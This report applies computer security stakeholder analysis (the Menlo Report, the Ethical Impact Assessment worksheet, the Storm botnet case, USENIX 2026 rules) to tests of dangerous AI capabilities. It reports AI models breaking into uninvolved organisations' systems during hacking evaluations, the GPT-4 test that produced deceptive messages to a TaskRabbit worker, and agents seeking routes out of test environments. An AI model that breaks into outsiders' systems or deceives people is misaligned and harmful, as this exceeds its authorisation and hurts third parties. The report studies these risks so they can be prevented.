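# Mapping who is exposed by tests of dangerous AI capabilities, using the methods of computer security research ethics

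## Background: research ethics in computer security and tests of dangerous AI capabilities

A capability evaluation is a test of whether an AI model can do something dangerous, such as break into computer systems or help someone make a biological weapon. AI developers, contractors, government institutes and academic teams run these tests, often before a model is released, and developers use the results to decide whether to release the model and with what protections. The tests themselves can do harm. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, during an internal test of hacking ability. Later that month Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described break-ins at three other organisations, which, like Hugging Face, had not agreed to take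 part in a test.

One problem in evaluating dangerous AI capabilities is working out, before a test begins, which people and organisations besides the evaluator it could harm. Computer security researchers face a similar problem because their studies of networks, malicious software and software flaws often affect people who never volunteered. They have developed a practice of listing everyone a study may affect and tracing how harm could reach them. In this practice, a stakeholder is any person, group or institution that can affect a study or be affected by it. An exposure is a path by which the study could harm a stakeholder, whether or not harm follows. Outsiders are the people and organisations that a test exposes without their agreement.

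Researchers have already applied the ethical principles behind this practice to neighbouring fields. *A Guide to Stakeholder Analysis for Cybersecurity Researchers* (2025) mentions adversarial machine learning, the study of how attackers can fool or subvert AI systems. No published work appears to have applied the whole practice to capability evaluations.

### How a capability evaluation runs

*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes whether a model is capable of causing extreme harm from whether it has a propensity to do so. Capability evaluations address the first question. The paper's list of dangerous capabilities includes hacking, deception, political manipulation, help with weapons, and "self-proliferation", a model's ability to break out of its local environment and run copies of itself elsewhere.

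An evaluation needs a task, a model with some tools, an environment for the model to work in, and a way to score the result. Hacking tests are often capture-the-flag challenges. Anthropic gives the model a fictional scenario and tells it that a piece of secret information, the flag, is on another machine on the network. The model has to break in and retrieve the flag by any method it can find. Scoring is simple because the model either retrieves the flag or fails to.

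OpenAI (2026) described a more elaborate test that the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, started on 25 July 2026. The institute used cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for testing hacking ability. The model had to compromise three connected environments and retrieve a final flag. Its instructions listed the networks it could attack and several systems that were off limits. The institute also gave it live internet access so it could download tools and work under conditions closer to those of a human attacker.

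Other abilities are harder to score by machine, and some tests involve people as judges or conversation partners. Shevlane and colleagues mention a Google DeepMind game, "Make-me-say", in which the model must get an unaware human partner to say a particular word.

Test results can inform decisions about training and release. Shevlane and colleagues proposed that sufficiently worrying results should delay or pause a training run. After training, the developer can withhold the model or release it with tighter restrictions. Anthropic uses its hacking tests to design safeguards before release. It began running them in February 2025 with a set of 40 capture-the-flag challenges and has since added benchmarks. Testing is now extensive, and the company's July 2026 review of its records covered 141,006 runs in which a model could have obtained internet access.

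### Why evaluators reduce safeguards

A public AI product normally has several layers of protection. Developers train the model to refuse dangerous requests. Separate programs, called classifiers, screen requests and answers and stop some of what the training misses. The company also monitors use for signs of abuse. Evaluators often turn off some of these protections, though how many varies. The models in Anthropic's three incidents ran without the usual classifiers and monitoring but kept their safety training. For some other tests, Anthropic uses "helpful-only" versions, which lack that training too.

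Evaluators test models without safeguards mainly because a model that refuses to write an attack gets the same score as one that could not have written it, and they need to tell the two apart. They also want to estimate what a determined attacker could do. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) reproduces a passage from one developer's framework that commits the company to testing a version of the model that almost never refuses on safety grounds, at its most capable settings and with the best supporting software available. The company treats the result as a lower bound on what an adversary could extract, because people keep finding better ways to draw abilities out of a model. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) argues for testing without safeguards even if attackers are extremely unlikely to get around them, to prepare for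 the worst case.

All of this makes sense as measurement, but it also removes protections that would otherwise shield everyone else from the model. Anthropic acknowledged that the safeguards on its public models would have blocked the behaviour in its three incidents, and that leaving them off is safe only when containment works. Containment means the barriers that keep the model inside the test environment. With safeguards reduced, much more depends on those barriers, and the evaluator has to build them before knowing what the model can do, because the test is meant to find that out.

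The behaviour of the tested system adds to the difficulty. When an ordinary program fails a test, a developer changes it and runs the test again. Lu (2026), in *Safe AI Evaluation*, points out that an AI agent, meaning a model that plans and takes actions through tools, can respond to failure within the same run by planning again, trying another tool, searching somewhere else or writing new code. An evaluation that sets a goal but not a method puts pressure on the agent to find a route that works, which may lead outside the simulation. *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (2026) concludes that the test environment belongs in the threat model, the engineer's account of what could go wrong and from where. A single evaluation can supply an open-ended objective, tools for running code, a way to search and realistic material to work on.

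It is debatable how much more dangerous a test becomes as it becomes more realistic. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (March 2026) concedes that a maximally realistic test with no precautions could cause the harm it is meant to help prevent, but also argues that testers can make current tests much more realistic without making them significantly more dangerous. They can choose goals that are unlikely to lead to real harm, limit the incentives for harmful actions, or build environments where harm is very difficult, such as capture-the-flag set-ups. However, the three break-ins that Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 all happened during capture-the-flag challenges, so the format alone does not make a test safe. The argument may still hold for environments that do make harm very difficult, but someone has to check that each one does.

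### The risk of a model and the risk of testing it

Most discussion of dangerous capabilities concerns how criminals, careless users or the model itself could use them to cause harm after release. Capability evaluations are meant to estimate that risk. Testing can also cause harm, such as damage to a stranger's server or distress to participants in an experiment, even if the model is never released or turns out to be harmless. An evaluator who reduces safeguards accepts more danger during the test to get a better estimate of the danger after release. Outsiders bear part of that extra danger but have no say in the decision.

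In Lu's comparison, the operator of a released system keeps its safety controls fully active and blocks unsafe activity, whereas an evaluator may relax selected controls and let a failure continue inside a contained environment to see what the system does next. Lu notes that the resulting harm can fall on organisations that do not train, evaluate or host the model.

In 2023, Shevlane and colleagues had already listed "harms during the course of evaluation" among four hazards of testing. Their example was a test of OpenAI's GPT-4 in which the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, used the model to generate deceptive messages for a worker on TaskRabbit, a website where people hire others for odd jobs. They also warned that a badly managed test of self-proliferation could end in actual proliferation. For the most part, though, they pictured a model's contact with the outside world growing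 in steps as evidence of its safety built up, with the large increase coming at release. A hacking test with live internet access and reduced safeguards does not fit that picture well, because it gives a model considerable contact with the world before that evidence exists.

The risk also continues after the run ends. The same paper pointed out that published results could encourage new weapons programmes, that other people could train models on the test questions, and that methods for drawing out dangerous abilities would be useful to attackers. It also raised concerns about models that researchers deliberately train to be dangerous for study. Anyone with a copy of such a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, can run it and alter it, for example by training it to stop refusing requests.

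Governments have begun to treat testing as a source of incidents. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), voluntary guidance from the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA, covers the training and evaluation of what the US government now calls "super intelligence". Coordination with affected parties is the eighth of its ten practices and falls in the last of its five stages, reporting. This coordination is useful to outsiders whose systems a model has already entered, but it does not involve working out beforehand who those outsiders might be.

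### From human subjects to human harm

The ethics of research on people developed largely in response to abuse. After the Second World War, the Nuremberg trials produced a code for judging doctors who had experimented on concentration camp prisoners. In the United States, the Tuskegee study left disadvantaged Black men with untreated syphilis long after effective treatment became generally available. In 1974, Congress created a national commission to identify the principles that should govern research on people, and the commission completed *The Belmont Report* in April 1979.

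The Belmont Report sets out three principles. Respect for persons means treating people as able to make their own decisions and protecting those who are less able to do so. In practice, this requires informed consent. Beneficence means avoiding harm, and maximising possible benefits while minimising possible harms. Justice concerns who bears the burdens of research and who gets the benefits. The commission that wrote the report was especially wary of researchers choosing people as subjects because they are easy to reach or manipulate.

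US federal agencies put these principles into practice through a shared regulation, the Common Rule. Its current text, *Protection of Human Subjects*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, applies to research on human subjects that a participating federal agency conducts, supports or regulates, and it relies on institutional review boards, committees that must approve such research before it starts. A human subject is "a living individual" about whom an investigator does one of two things:

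- obtains information or biological samples through intervention or interaction with that person, and then uses, studies or analyses them; or
- obtains, uses, studies, analyses or generates private information or biological samples that can identify the person.

This definition does not clearly cover studies of networks and software. A researcher who scans servers or takes apart a computer virus is studying machines, and a company that owns the machines is not a living individual. *The Menlo Report* (2012), a framework for research on information and communication technology, says that researchers in the field often never contacted a review board because they did not know they needed its review or believed their work did not involve human subjects. Its lead authors, David Dittrich and Erin Kenneally, thought this belief came partly from misreading the definition. "Intervention" includes manipulating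 a person's environment for research purposes, which could include the person's computer, and private information could include electronic communications.

But the narrowness was partly real. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, boards also should not consider the possible long-range effects of applying the knowledge that a study produces. On a plain reading, that could exclude much of the harm that follows when criminals learn from a published result. As late as 2021, *Best Practices for Notification Studies for Security and Privacy Issues* described many boards as concentrating on whether an experiment counted as human-subject research and neglecting its other effects.

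*The Menlo Report* came out of sixteen months of workshops with funding from the US Department of Homeland Security. It is guidance rather than official policy of that department, as Dittrich, Kenneally and Bailey (2013) noted in *Applying Ethical Principles to Information and Communication Technology Research*. Its main proposal was that researchers and boards consider a study's "human-harming potential", and not only whether it has human subjects. The examples include medical implants, the control systems of critical infrastructure, and malicious software running on other people's machines. A study of any of these could hurt somebody without collecting information about anyone. The working group thought such harm was easy to miss because technology puts distance between researchers and the people their work affects, and allows a mistake to reach many of them quickly.

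The working group kept the three Belmont principles and widened them. Respect for persons now covers people who are affected by a study but are not its targets. Beneficence requires researchers to assess risks and benefits for all stakeholders and to plan how to limit any harm that occurs. Under justice, the group asked who benefits when researchers publish a software flaw, since criminals may exploit it before anyone can repair it.

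The fourth principle, respect for law and public interest, was implicit in Belmont's principle of beneficence. The working group made it explicit because a single study may fall under many laws, some of which conflict across borders, and because legal duties are hard to meet when a researcher cannot tell who the stakeholders are. Under this principle, researchers should find out which laws and contracts apply, be open about their methods and results, and be accountable for their actions. Obeying the law is often, but not always, enough to respect the public interest. Where laws conflict with each other or with the public interest, researchers need an ethically defensible justification and must be prepared to accept the consequences.

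One of the working group's examples resembles a capability evaluation. A researcher runs live malicious software on a private platform to observe how it communicates with the criminals who control it. Despite several layers of protection, the software could escape and infect other people's computers. The group wanted reviewers to weigh the possible infections against what users already put up with in everyday computing and against the value of understanding the software, and it did not conclude that such research is wrong.

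Security researchers still refer to the framework. In *[Extended] Ethics in Computer Security Research* (2025), an interview study, its principles were among the first things they brought up when discussing ethics. *Ethical Frameworks and Computer Security Trolley Problems* (2023) credits the framework with making ethical practice easier to adopt, since researchers can apply the principles without becoming ethicists, but also argues for adding more moral philosophy. Because the principles do not identify the people to whom they apply, Dittrich, Kenneally and their colleagues put a systematic stakeholder analysis before applying any of the four. Their list of stakeholders extends from ordinary computer users to criminals.

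## How security researchers list stakeholders and map exposure

A stakeholder analysis starts from the plan for a study, which covers the research question, the systems and data the study will touch, the method, and what the researchers mean to publish. The researchers then draw up an exposure map, a table with a row for each stakeholder and a column for each stage of the study. Each cell records what that stakeholder is exposed to at that stage. With the map in hand, the researchers can change the method, seek outside review, hold back some results or abandon the study.

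The procedure is spread across three documents. *The Menlo Report* lists stakeholders but has no table to fill in. *A Guide to Stakeholder Analysis for Cybersecurity Researchers* has a longer list and links it to research methods. The table comes from a worksheet that members of the Menlo working group developed separately.

In their guide, James Davis and four colleagues recommend listing stakeholders at least twice, once during the initial design and again when the researchers have worked out the method in detail. Researchers find some stakeholders only by looking at how the people already on the list interact with others.

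### Listing the stakeholders

The Menlo working group divided the people and organisations that a study can affect into seven groups:

- researchers in companies, universities and government;
- human subjects, "non-subjects" and other users of the technology;
- malicious actors, such as criminals who could misuse the results;
- owners and providers of networks and platforms;
- law enforcement agencies;
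- other parts of government, including the military and intelligence agencies;
- society as a whole.

Non-subjects are people whom a study affects without targeting them. They include the users of a computer system under study, who may lose access to it or some of their privacy. Victims of computer crime can also be non-subjects, because studying a criminal network may affect the people whose machines it has infected.

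*The Menlo Report* suggests that researchers look for less obvious stakeholders by starting with the information in the study. They ask whom it identifies and what it reveals about those people's behaviour, communications and relationships. Exposing one person's private messages can also hurt their family and friends. Researchers then look for organisations outside the research that rely on the same systems or information and would suffer if these became unavailable or corrupted.

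Malicious actors are on the list because they could use the results to do harm. They can exploit published flaws, and they can read published analyses of their own malicious software to learn what defenders know. The working group asks researchers to understand and limit these effects, which is different from protecting the criminals' interests. Network and platform owners have property and customer relationships to protect. They also stand between researchers and users, and can sometimes consent on the users' behalf.

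Davis and colleagues list 13 categories of stakeholders. In their terms, direct stakeholders take part in the research or have a short, observable link to it, while indirect stakeholders are affected through a longer chain of causes.

| Category | Link to the study | Who belongs to it |
|---|---|---|
| Study participants | Direct | People who provide data in interviews, surveys or experiments |
| System operators | Direct | People or teams who run the systems under study |
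| Software maintainers | Direct | Developers of the software under study |
| Data subjects | Direct | People whose personal data appears in the study's datasets or logs |
| Research team | Direct | The investigators, who may face legal, professional or reputational risk |
| End users | Indirect | Users of the affected systems |
| Vulnerable populations | Indirect | Groups that an attack or disclosure would hurt most, such as activists and minors |
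| Adversaries | Indirect | People who might use published results to carry out attacks |
| Broader public | Indirect | Society at large, particularly if trust in infrastructure or institutions suffers |
| Research community | Indirect | Researchers who reuse the work and inherit any harms in it |
| Technology community | Indirect | People who put the work into practice and inherit any harms in it |
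| Private institutions | Indirect | Companies and sponsors whose systems, data or reputations the study may touch |
| Public institutions | Indirect | Governments and public bodies in the same position |

The two lists largely overlap. Davis and colleagues separate the people who write software from those who run it, and put vulnerable populations in their own category. The Menlo group separates police from the rest of government, which makes it easier to notice that a study of criminals might disrupt an investigation.

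Whether a stakeholder is direct or indirect depends on the study. The 13 categories assume a project that improves an organisation's internal systems and collects data from its engineers, so system operators count as direct. In one of the guide's worked examples, a search for flaws in the software that connects small devices to networks, the operators are indirect. Davis and colleagues are not always consistent. Their discussion of that example lists adversaries as direct stakeholders, but their summary table lists them as indirect. Including a stakeholder probably matters more than whether it is classed as direct or indirect.

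The guide is a practical aid, and its authors do not report testing whether it helps people find more stakeholders. All four worked examples are the authors' own papers, because they did not want to seem to blame anyone else. They acknowledge that ChatGPT wrote much of the first draft, which they supervised and revised.

### Tracing how harm could reach them

Davis and colleagues' rule is that the problem a study addresses determines whom it exposes, and the method determines how the harm arises. A study of password reuse exposes users and the services they log in to. A study of flaws in a communication protocol has more effect on the people who maintain and run the software.

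To show what the method contributes, they compare two ways of studying the security of the software supply chain, the outside code and tools a program depends on. Analyzing widely used software packages may reveal flaws that attackers can exploit. Interviewing developers may harm their privacy or reputation if they disclose inside knowledge of how their employers work.

The rule is a useful first approximation, but the method also affects who the stakeholders are. Interviews bring in interviewees, whom a study of packages would not involve at all. The guide allows for this with a table that lists typical direct stakeholders for each group of methods:

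| Research method | Typical direct stakeholders |
|---|---|
| Controlled experiments, surveys, interviews | Study participants |
| Case studies and action research, which examine or intervene in a real organisation | Internal developers, administrators, system maintainers |
| Repository mining and corpus analysis, which examine public code, flaw reports or usage data | Maintainers of open-source software, contributors, downstream users |
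| Tool evaluation, benchmarking | Tool developers, analysts, operators of affected systems |
| Simulation, optimisation | Simulated users, designers of real systems, policymakers |
| Longitudinal studies, research on research | Research community, earlier authors, funding agencies |
| Systematic reviews, replication | Authors of the original studies, readers of the reviews, developers of research methods |

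Many studies use several methods, so researchers combine the rows. For example, a hacking test on a cyber range is both a benchmark and a simulation. The simulation row omits people whose real systems the study might damage, which is reasonable only if the simulation is properly closed off.

The worked examples show what researchers write down for each stakeholder. In their study of network software, Davis and colleagues analysed 61 reported flaws in six software packages and built a tool to find more. They identified two ways the work could help attackers, who could exploit a published flaw before the maintainers repaired it or use the tool to find flaws in other software. In a related study, they noted that repairs can cause harm too, because operators may have to interrupt a service to install them.

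Another example is an interview study of 18 practitioners from 13 organisations about software signing, which proves who made a program and that nobody has altered it. If an interviewee's identity leaked, they could face trouble at work, and their employer could attract regulators or attackers. Interviewees' answers could expose weaknesses in how their employer signs software, even if they had no say in it. The study could also indirectly harm other software producers, standards bodies and customers if its findings reduced confidence in signing generally.

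Researchers also need to know what kinds of harm to look for. *The Menlo Report* lists harm to the confidentiality, availability and integrity of systems, followed by harm to privacy, reputation, emotional well-being, finances and legal rights. It suggests reading the laws that apply to a study and asking which interests each law protects. A law against intercepting messages, for example, protects an interest in private communication that the study might damage. The working group adds that the law changes at a different pace from technology, so researchers who rely on it alone may miss some harms.

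This tracing is difficult in security research because effects spread through connected systems and may appear only after a delay, and because attackers change their behaviour in response to what researchers publish. Responsibility can also be hard to assign. In an example from Davis and colleagues, researchers document an insecure design to warn defenders, and someone unconnected with the study then builds it into malicious software.

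### The Ethical Impact Assessment worksheet

The worksheet began as a set of questions, which Kenneally, Bailey and Maughan published as a prototype in *A Framework for Understanding and Applying Ethical Principles* (2010) to get comments on the Menlo working group's early ideas. Bailey, Kenneally and Dittrich turned it into a grid in *A Refined Ethical Impact Assessment Tool and a Case Study* (2012). They had applied the first version to their own and other people's research and kept recording the same kinds of risk, many of which depended on the stage a study had reached rather than on its method.

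The grid therefore divides a study into three stages. Collection is the gathering of data. Use covers working with the data and with computer systems, whether these are the object of the research or a means of doing it. Disclosure is the release of data or of information about flaws. At each stage, researchers consider the same seven matters, which the worksheet groups under the four Menlo principles:

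| Principle | What researchers assess at each stage |
|---|---|
| Respect for persons | Informed consent |
| Beneficence | Harms; benefits; mitigation of harms that occur |
| Justice | Fairness and equity |
| Respect for law and public interest | Compliance; transparency and accountability |

This makes 21 rows. The columns are stakeholders: researchers, data subjects and end users, network and platform providers, malicious actors, government and law enforcement, and society. In the cell for harms to end users at the disclosure stage, for instance, a researcher might write that criminals could exploit a published flaw before users install the fix. A blank cell may mean that the study poses no risk there or that nobody has thought about it, so it helps to record which.

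Bailey and colleagues added the stakeholder columns mainly to catch harm that is indirect or passes through intermediaries. A study that disrupts an internet service provider also affects the provider's customers, some of whom may have customers of their own.

For studies of computer crime, they also drew up a more detailed classification with three roles, which Dittrich defines in a set of slides. Primary stakeholders are those a project ultimately affects, secondary stakeholders are the intermediaries who deliver its benefits or harms, and key stakeholders can strongly influence whether it succeeds. Bailey and colleagues divide each role into "positively inclined" and "negatively inclined" parties. An ordinary internet service provider and a "bulletproof" hosting company, which serves criminals, are both secondary stakeholders, but the hosting company is negatively inclined. The worksheet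 has a single column for malicious actors and leaves a fuller treatment to later versions.

A more serious limitation is that the three stages follow the life of data, while some research can hurt people without involving data about anybody, for example by interfering with a computer system they depend on. Bailey and colleagues called this the hardest kind of risk to assess with the worksheet, because the stages do not fit all the stakeholders or the risks unrelated to data. They considered the tool suitable for most low- to medium-risk research, but thought it might not be detailed enough for studies of large-scale computer crime or of flaws that threaten life or property.

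This limitation matters for capability evaluations. If a model damages a server during a hacking test, the harm occurs during the test itself, whether or not the evaluator collects or publishes anything about the server's owner. The worksheet's broad definition of "use" could cover this harm, but the heading does little to bring it to mind.

### A worked example: the Storm botnet

Bailey and colleagues tried the worksheet on *Spamalytics* (Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues, 2008), a study that had caused ethical debate among security researchers. Kanich and colleagues wanted to know how often spam leads to a sale, and could see no indirect way to measure it. They would have to advertise a shop through spam and count the buyers, but sending spam themselves would raise obvious legal and ethical problems.

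The researchers instead used a botnet, a network of computers that criminals have infected and control remotely. The botnet, called Storm, had three levels. Master servers issued instructions, proxy machines passed them on, and worker machines sent the spam. The researchers infected eight of their own virtual machines, which Storm accepted as proxies. This let them intercept every instruction sent to the workers that connected to those machines. They changed the web links in the spam so that anyone who clicked would reach a site the researchers controlled.

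The researchers built two kinds of site. One imitated an online pharmacy that Storm advertised, and the other imitated an electronic postcard site that Storm used to infect new machines. Visitors to the pharmacy could fill a shopping basket, but they got an error message at checkout before they could enter payment details. The postcard site replaced the malicious program with a harmless one that, when run, sent a short message to the researchers' server and closed.

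Over three spam campaigns in spring 2008, 75,869 worker machines connected to the researchers' proxies and received instructions to send about 470 million messages. Of nearly 350 million pharmacy messages, 28 led to an attempted purchase. The postcard campaigns led 541 people to run the harmless program.

In the original paper, Kanich and colleagues defended the ethics of their study by writing that "we strictly reduce harm." The same people would have received the same spam without the study, because workers quickly switched to another proxy when one failed. The researchers' proxies sent no spam and infected no computers. The researchers only changed the links so that they led to safer sites.

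In 2012, Bailey and colleagues went through the study again with the worksheet. They identified the following stakeholders:

| Stakeholder group | Members in the Storm study | Did the researchers get consent? |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers | The study's own team; other teams analysing Storm at the same time | The assessment mentions none from other teams |
| Data subjects and end users | Users of infected computers; people who received the spam | No |
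| Network, platform and service providers | The network hosting the proxies; webmail companies; domain registrars; internet providers of infected users; the peer-to-peer network that Storm used | Yes, from the host network, the webmail companies and the registrar of the imitation sites |
| Society | Everyone whom spam and online fraud affect | No |
| Government and law enforcement | The National Science Foundation, which was the main funder; police forces investigating Storm in several countries | The assessment mentions none from police |

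The researchers believed they could justify waiving consent for owners of infected computers and for people who received the spam. They could not feasibly find and notify the owners of thousands of infected home computers, and telling people about the study would have changed the behaviour they wanted to measure. But Bailey and colleagues pointed out that the decision to waive consent is often up to an ethics board.

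The assessment then covered each of the study's three stages. During collection, the researchers avoided taking names, addresses or card numbers, and they got the webmail companies' agreement partly to protect those companies' reputations. While using the data, the only sensitive information they kept was the internet addresses of infected machines, which they discarded after compiling their statistics. They also prepared to shut down the proxies if anyone attacked the host network in retaliation. When they published, they left out the addresses of infected machines and confidential details of the networks.

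Bailey and colleagues found several faults. The researchers had analysed the legal and ethical risks in advance but consulted their ethics board only after finishing the research, although federal regulations required them to do so beforehand. They did not tell the people they had deceived about the deception, though they might have done so with a pop-up message on the imitation sites. They made no evident effort to avoid interfering with police investigations or other research on the botnet. They published too little of their ethical reasoning, which put their reputations at risk. Bailey and colleagues also conceded that some people might see the harmless program as an intervention on the computers of people who had not agreed to take part, although they judged the potential harm very small.

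The case also shows how easily researchers can leave people off the list. Bailey and colleagues did not list the operators of Storm as stakeholders, even though the worksheet has a column for malicious actors. They also left out the legitimate companies whose trademarks and web designs the imitation sites might have infringed, but mentioned them later in the assessment, under harms. This supports the advice to revise the list while tracing the harms. In one passage, Bailey and colleagues also write incorrectly that visitors never received a program, whereas Kanich and colleagues describe giving them the harmless one.

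The case is weak evidence for the worksheet. One of the three assessors had advised the Storm researchers, and discussions around that time influenced the first version of the tool. The assessors also knew how the study had turned out. They showed how to fill in the worksheet, but not whether researchers who used it before the study would have noticed the same problems.

The argument from reducing harm is also harder to use outside the Storm study. It worked there because the criminals were already sending the spam and would have continued without the researchers. An evaluator who gives a model a hacking task is starting new activity, so if the model breaks into a stranger's server, the evaluator cannot argue that the break-in would have happened anyway.

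### What USENIX required in 2026

The USENIX Security Symposium, a leading computer security conference, made stakeholder analysis the default for every paper submitted to its 2026 edition. The year before, it required authors to consider ethics thoroughly but only encouraged them to think about all their stakeholders, and it did not require them to follow its ethics guidelines precisely.

USENIX's *Announcement and Call for Papers* (2026) introduced a set of formal requirements:

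- Each paper had to have an appendix called "Ethical Considerations", of up to one page, between the main text and the references.
- The appendix had to contain a stakeholder-based ethics analysis. Authors could use another approach if they justified it.
- On registering a paper, authors had to attest that they had read the conference's ethics material, that the team had considered the ethics of the research and believed both the research and its next steps to be ethical, and that the paper contained an appendix meeting the guidelines.

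The chairs could reject a paper without review if the appendix was missing, inadequate or wrongly named.

USENIX's guidelines also required the analysis to consider all possible stakeholders, including companies, society and the research team itself. Authors were expected to describe how the research had affected each stakeholder and how publication might affect it, immediately and in the future. They were also expected to name the ethical principles they had considered, and USENIX suggested the four Menlo principles as a starting point.

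Harm included financial loss, exposure to disturbing material, and violations of rights that cause no tangible damage, such as studying data that people expect to remain private. Authors had to report both the harms they had managed to reduce and those they had not. They also had to explain separately why they had gone ahead with the research and why they had chosen to publish it. Under the guidelines, the most ethical choice was sometimes to do neither.

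Authors had to do this analysis even if an ethics board had approved their research, because USENIX did not expect boards to understand security research well. They also had to do it if an earlier study had used the same procedure. USENIX considered it unethical to foresee a harm, carry out the research anyway, and then write about how others could avoid that harm.

A single page could not hold a completed worksheet with 21 rows and several columns, so reviewers would normally see a summary of the authors' reasoning rather than the full map.

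USENIX required the ethics appendix for only one edition. The 7 July 2026 revision of its *Announcement and Preliminary Call for Papers* (2026) made the appendix optional for the 2027 symposium, though still strongly encouraged. The organisers expect most papers to use established methods and need only limited ethical analysis, and they want to reserve greater effort for research with new or substantial risks. They can still reject a paper on ethical grounds or ask its authors for more information, and they refer authors to the 2026 guidelines for examples and methods of analysis.

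## Who is exposed by each type of capability evaluation

Capability evaluations use several research methods, and each exposes different people. A model that only answers written questions can do little harm to outsiders during the test. A model that talks to people can mislead them, and a model with internet access can interfere with computers outside the test.

The table below covers five common types of evaluation. It follows the rule in *A Guide to Stakeholder Analysis for Cybersecurity Researchers* that a study's method determines how harm arises. The guide's examples are all security studies, so the analysis in the table is original.

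| Type of evaluation | Direct stakeholders | Outsiders | Path of exposure | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question sets on hazardous knowledge | Experts who write or answer the questions; staff who check the model's answers | People whom an attacker could harm with the material | Questions or answers leak, or the evaluator publishes them | After the test |
| Agent tasks in a closed environment | The evaluator's staff; owners of the computers that host the test | Owners of connected systems; users of any real software inside the environment | The model gets out, or it finds a flaw in software that people use elsewhere | During the test; publication |
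| Agent tasks with internet access | The evaluator's staff; owners of the host computers; services that have agreed to take part | Anyone whose systems, accounts or data the model can reach | Break-ins, deceptive messages, overloaded services | During the test |
| Uplift studies | Participants; laboratory staff; developers of the tested models | People near the laboratory; people whom a participant or a reader could harm | Accidents; skills that participants keep; published methods and results | During the test; afterwards; publication |
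| Persuasion experiments | Participants who have agreed; people who read and score the conversations | Participants who have not agreed; people who hear false claims from participants; the online community, if the experiment uses one | False beliefs; inferred personal details; loss of trust | During the test; afterwards |

### Evaluations without human participants

A question set exposes few people while the model is answering it, because the model only produces text. Experts write the questions, and other experts often answer them to give the evaluator a human score for comparison. Those who answer may worry about their reputations if they score badly. The main danger to outsiders is that the questions and answers reach someone who can use them to cause harm.

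A test in a closed environment can expose outsiders even if the model never escapes. Evaluators often build realistic environments from real software, and a capable model may find an unknown flaw in that software. Everyone who uses the software then has an interest in how the evaluator stores the model's logs and whether the evaluator reports the flaw to its maintainers.

If a model has internet access, the test also exposes anyone the model can contact. In OpenAI's and Anthropic's 2026 hacking tests, those exposed included companies whose systems the models broke into. A model can also reach people outside the test through messages, as in the TaskRabbit test of GPT-4.

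### Uplift studies

An uplift study measures how much a model improves people's performance on a dangerous task. Researchers usually give one group access to AI models and compare it with a group that has only ordinary internet resources. The participants are human subjects in the traditional sense, so informed consent and ethics review fit these studies well.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind in a physical laboratory. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked in four-hour sessions in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The researchers randomly assigned 76 of them to use the internet without AI. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, which ran without safety classifiers.

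The participants attempted five tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. They received goals but no instructions, and had to work out which equipment and materials to use. The main measure was how many people completed the three central tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) did so, not a significant difference.

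The AI group succeeded more often at growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%), though this difference narrowly missed statistical significance. It also tended to get further through the steps of each task. Pooling the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI access made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62.

Every participant gave written informed consent. The recruitment and consent materials emphasised that people could decline or withdraw without penalty and would still be paid for their time. A commercial ethics board, Advarra, approved the protocol and all amendments. Participants completed safety training before the study began.

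The trial put participants' privacy at risk as well as their physical safety. The researchers kept chat logs and search histories, and monitored how people used the study's computers. Participants worked under pseudonyms such as "Wise Wolf", a measure meant to help keep assessors from knowing who had used AI, which also gave participants some protection.

#### What participants learned

Participants in an uplift study may learn the skills that make the evaluator worried about the model. Hong and colleagues dealt with this mainly through their choice of tasks. They used human cells that had tested negative for pathogens, a harmless strain of bacteria and a virus that does not cause disease. The materials for different tasks were unrelated, so participants practised separate steps rather than one continuous procedure.

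The researchers also prohibited participants from studying the topics outside the sessions and let them use the study's AI and internet access only during study hours. These rules helped keep outside learning from affecting the comparison, but they could not limit what people did after the trial. The last follow-up was on 22 August 2025, the final day of the study.

Nine people in the trial completed the central tasks, and about 95 learned to keep human cells growing. Growing cells is a routine skill in biology, so the trial probably added little to the danger the public already faced. A similar study with more hazardous tasks, or a much more helpful model, would be harder to defend on this ground. Hong and colleagues list eligibility criteria covering age, availability, English and previous experience, but none concerning why a person wants to learn laboratory skills.

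#### Who else an uplift study exposes

Laboratory staff and people near the building share the risk of an accident. The developers of the tested models have their reputations at stake and can face pressure to add restrictions if the models prove helpful. The public is exposed if a participant misuses the training or someone else misuses the published paper.

Hong and colleagues asked an advisory board of experts in biosecurity, virology and national security to assess the ethical risks of publishing, and the board then authorised publication. It included one representative from each of two funders, the charity Sentinel Bio and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of AI developers. The funders had no authority over the study's design or conduct, but the Forum's members had an interest in the results, and its representative helped approve their release.

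A reassuring result can also expose the public if people rely on it too much. The researchers designed the trial assuming that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group would complete the central tasks. So few people succeeded that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as a worst-case estimate. The models tested date from mid-2025, and current ones are far more capable.

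Even within biology, different test methods expose people to different risks. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices written questions and programming tasks to do on a computer, some lasting up to 13 hours. The study involved no laboratory work, so it carried no risk of a laboratory accident. AI access raised the participants' accuracy from about 5% to more than 17%. Among those with access, 89.6% gave no sign of difficulty getting past the models' safeguards.

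Consent is more of a concern in this study than in the laboratory trial, because most of those who did the written tasks were staff paid by the hour. Hourly pay gave them little reason to cheat, as Zhang and colleagues point out, but employees may also find it harder than strangers to refuse or withdraw. An evaluator who uses staff therefore needs to make sure that refusing does not affect their work.

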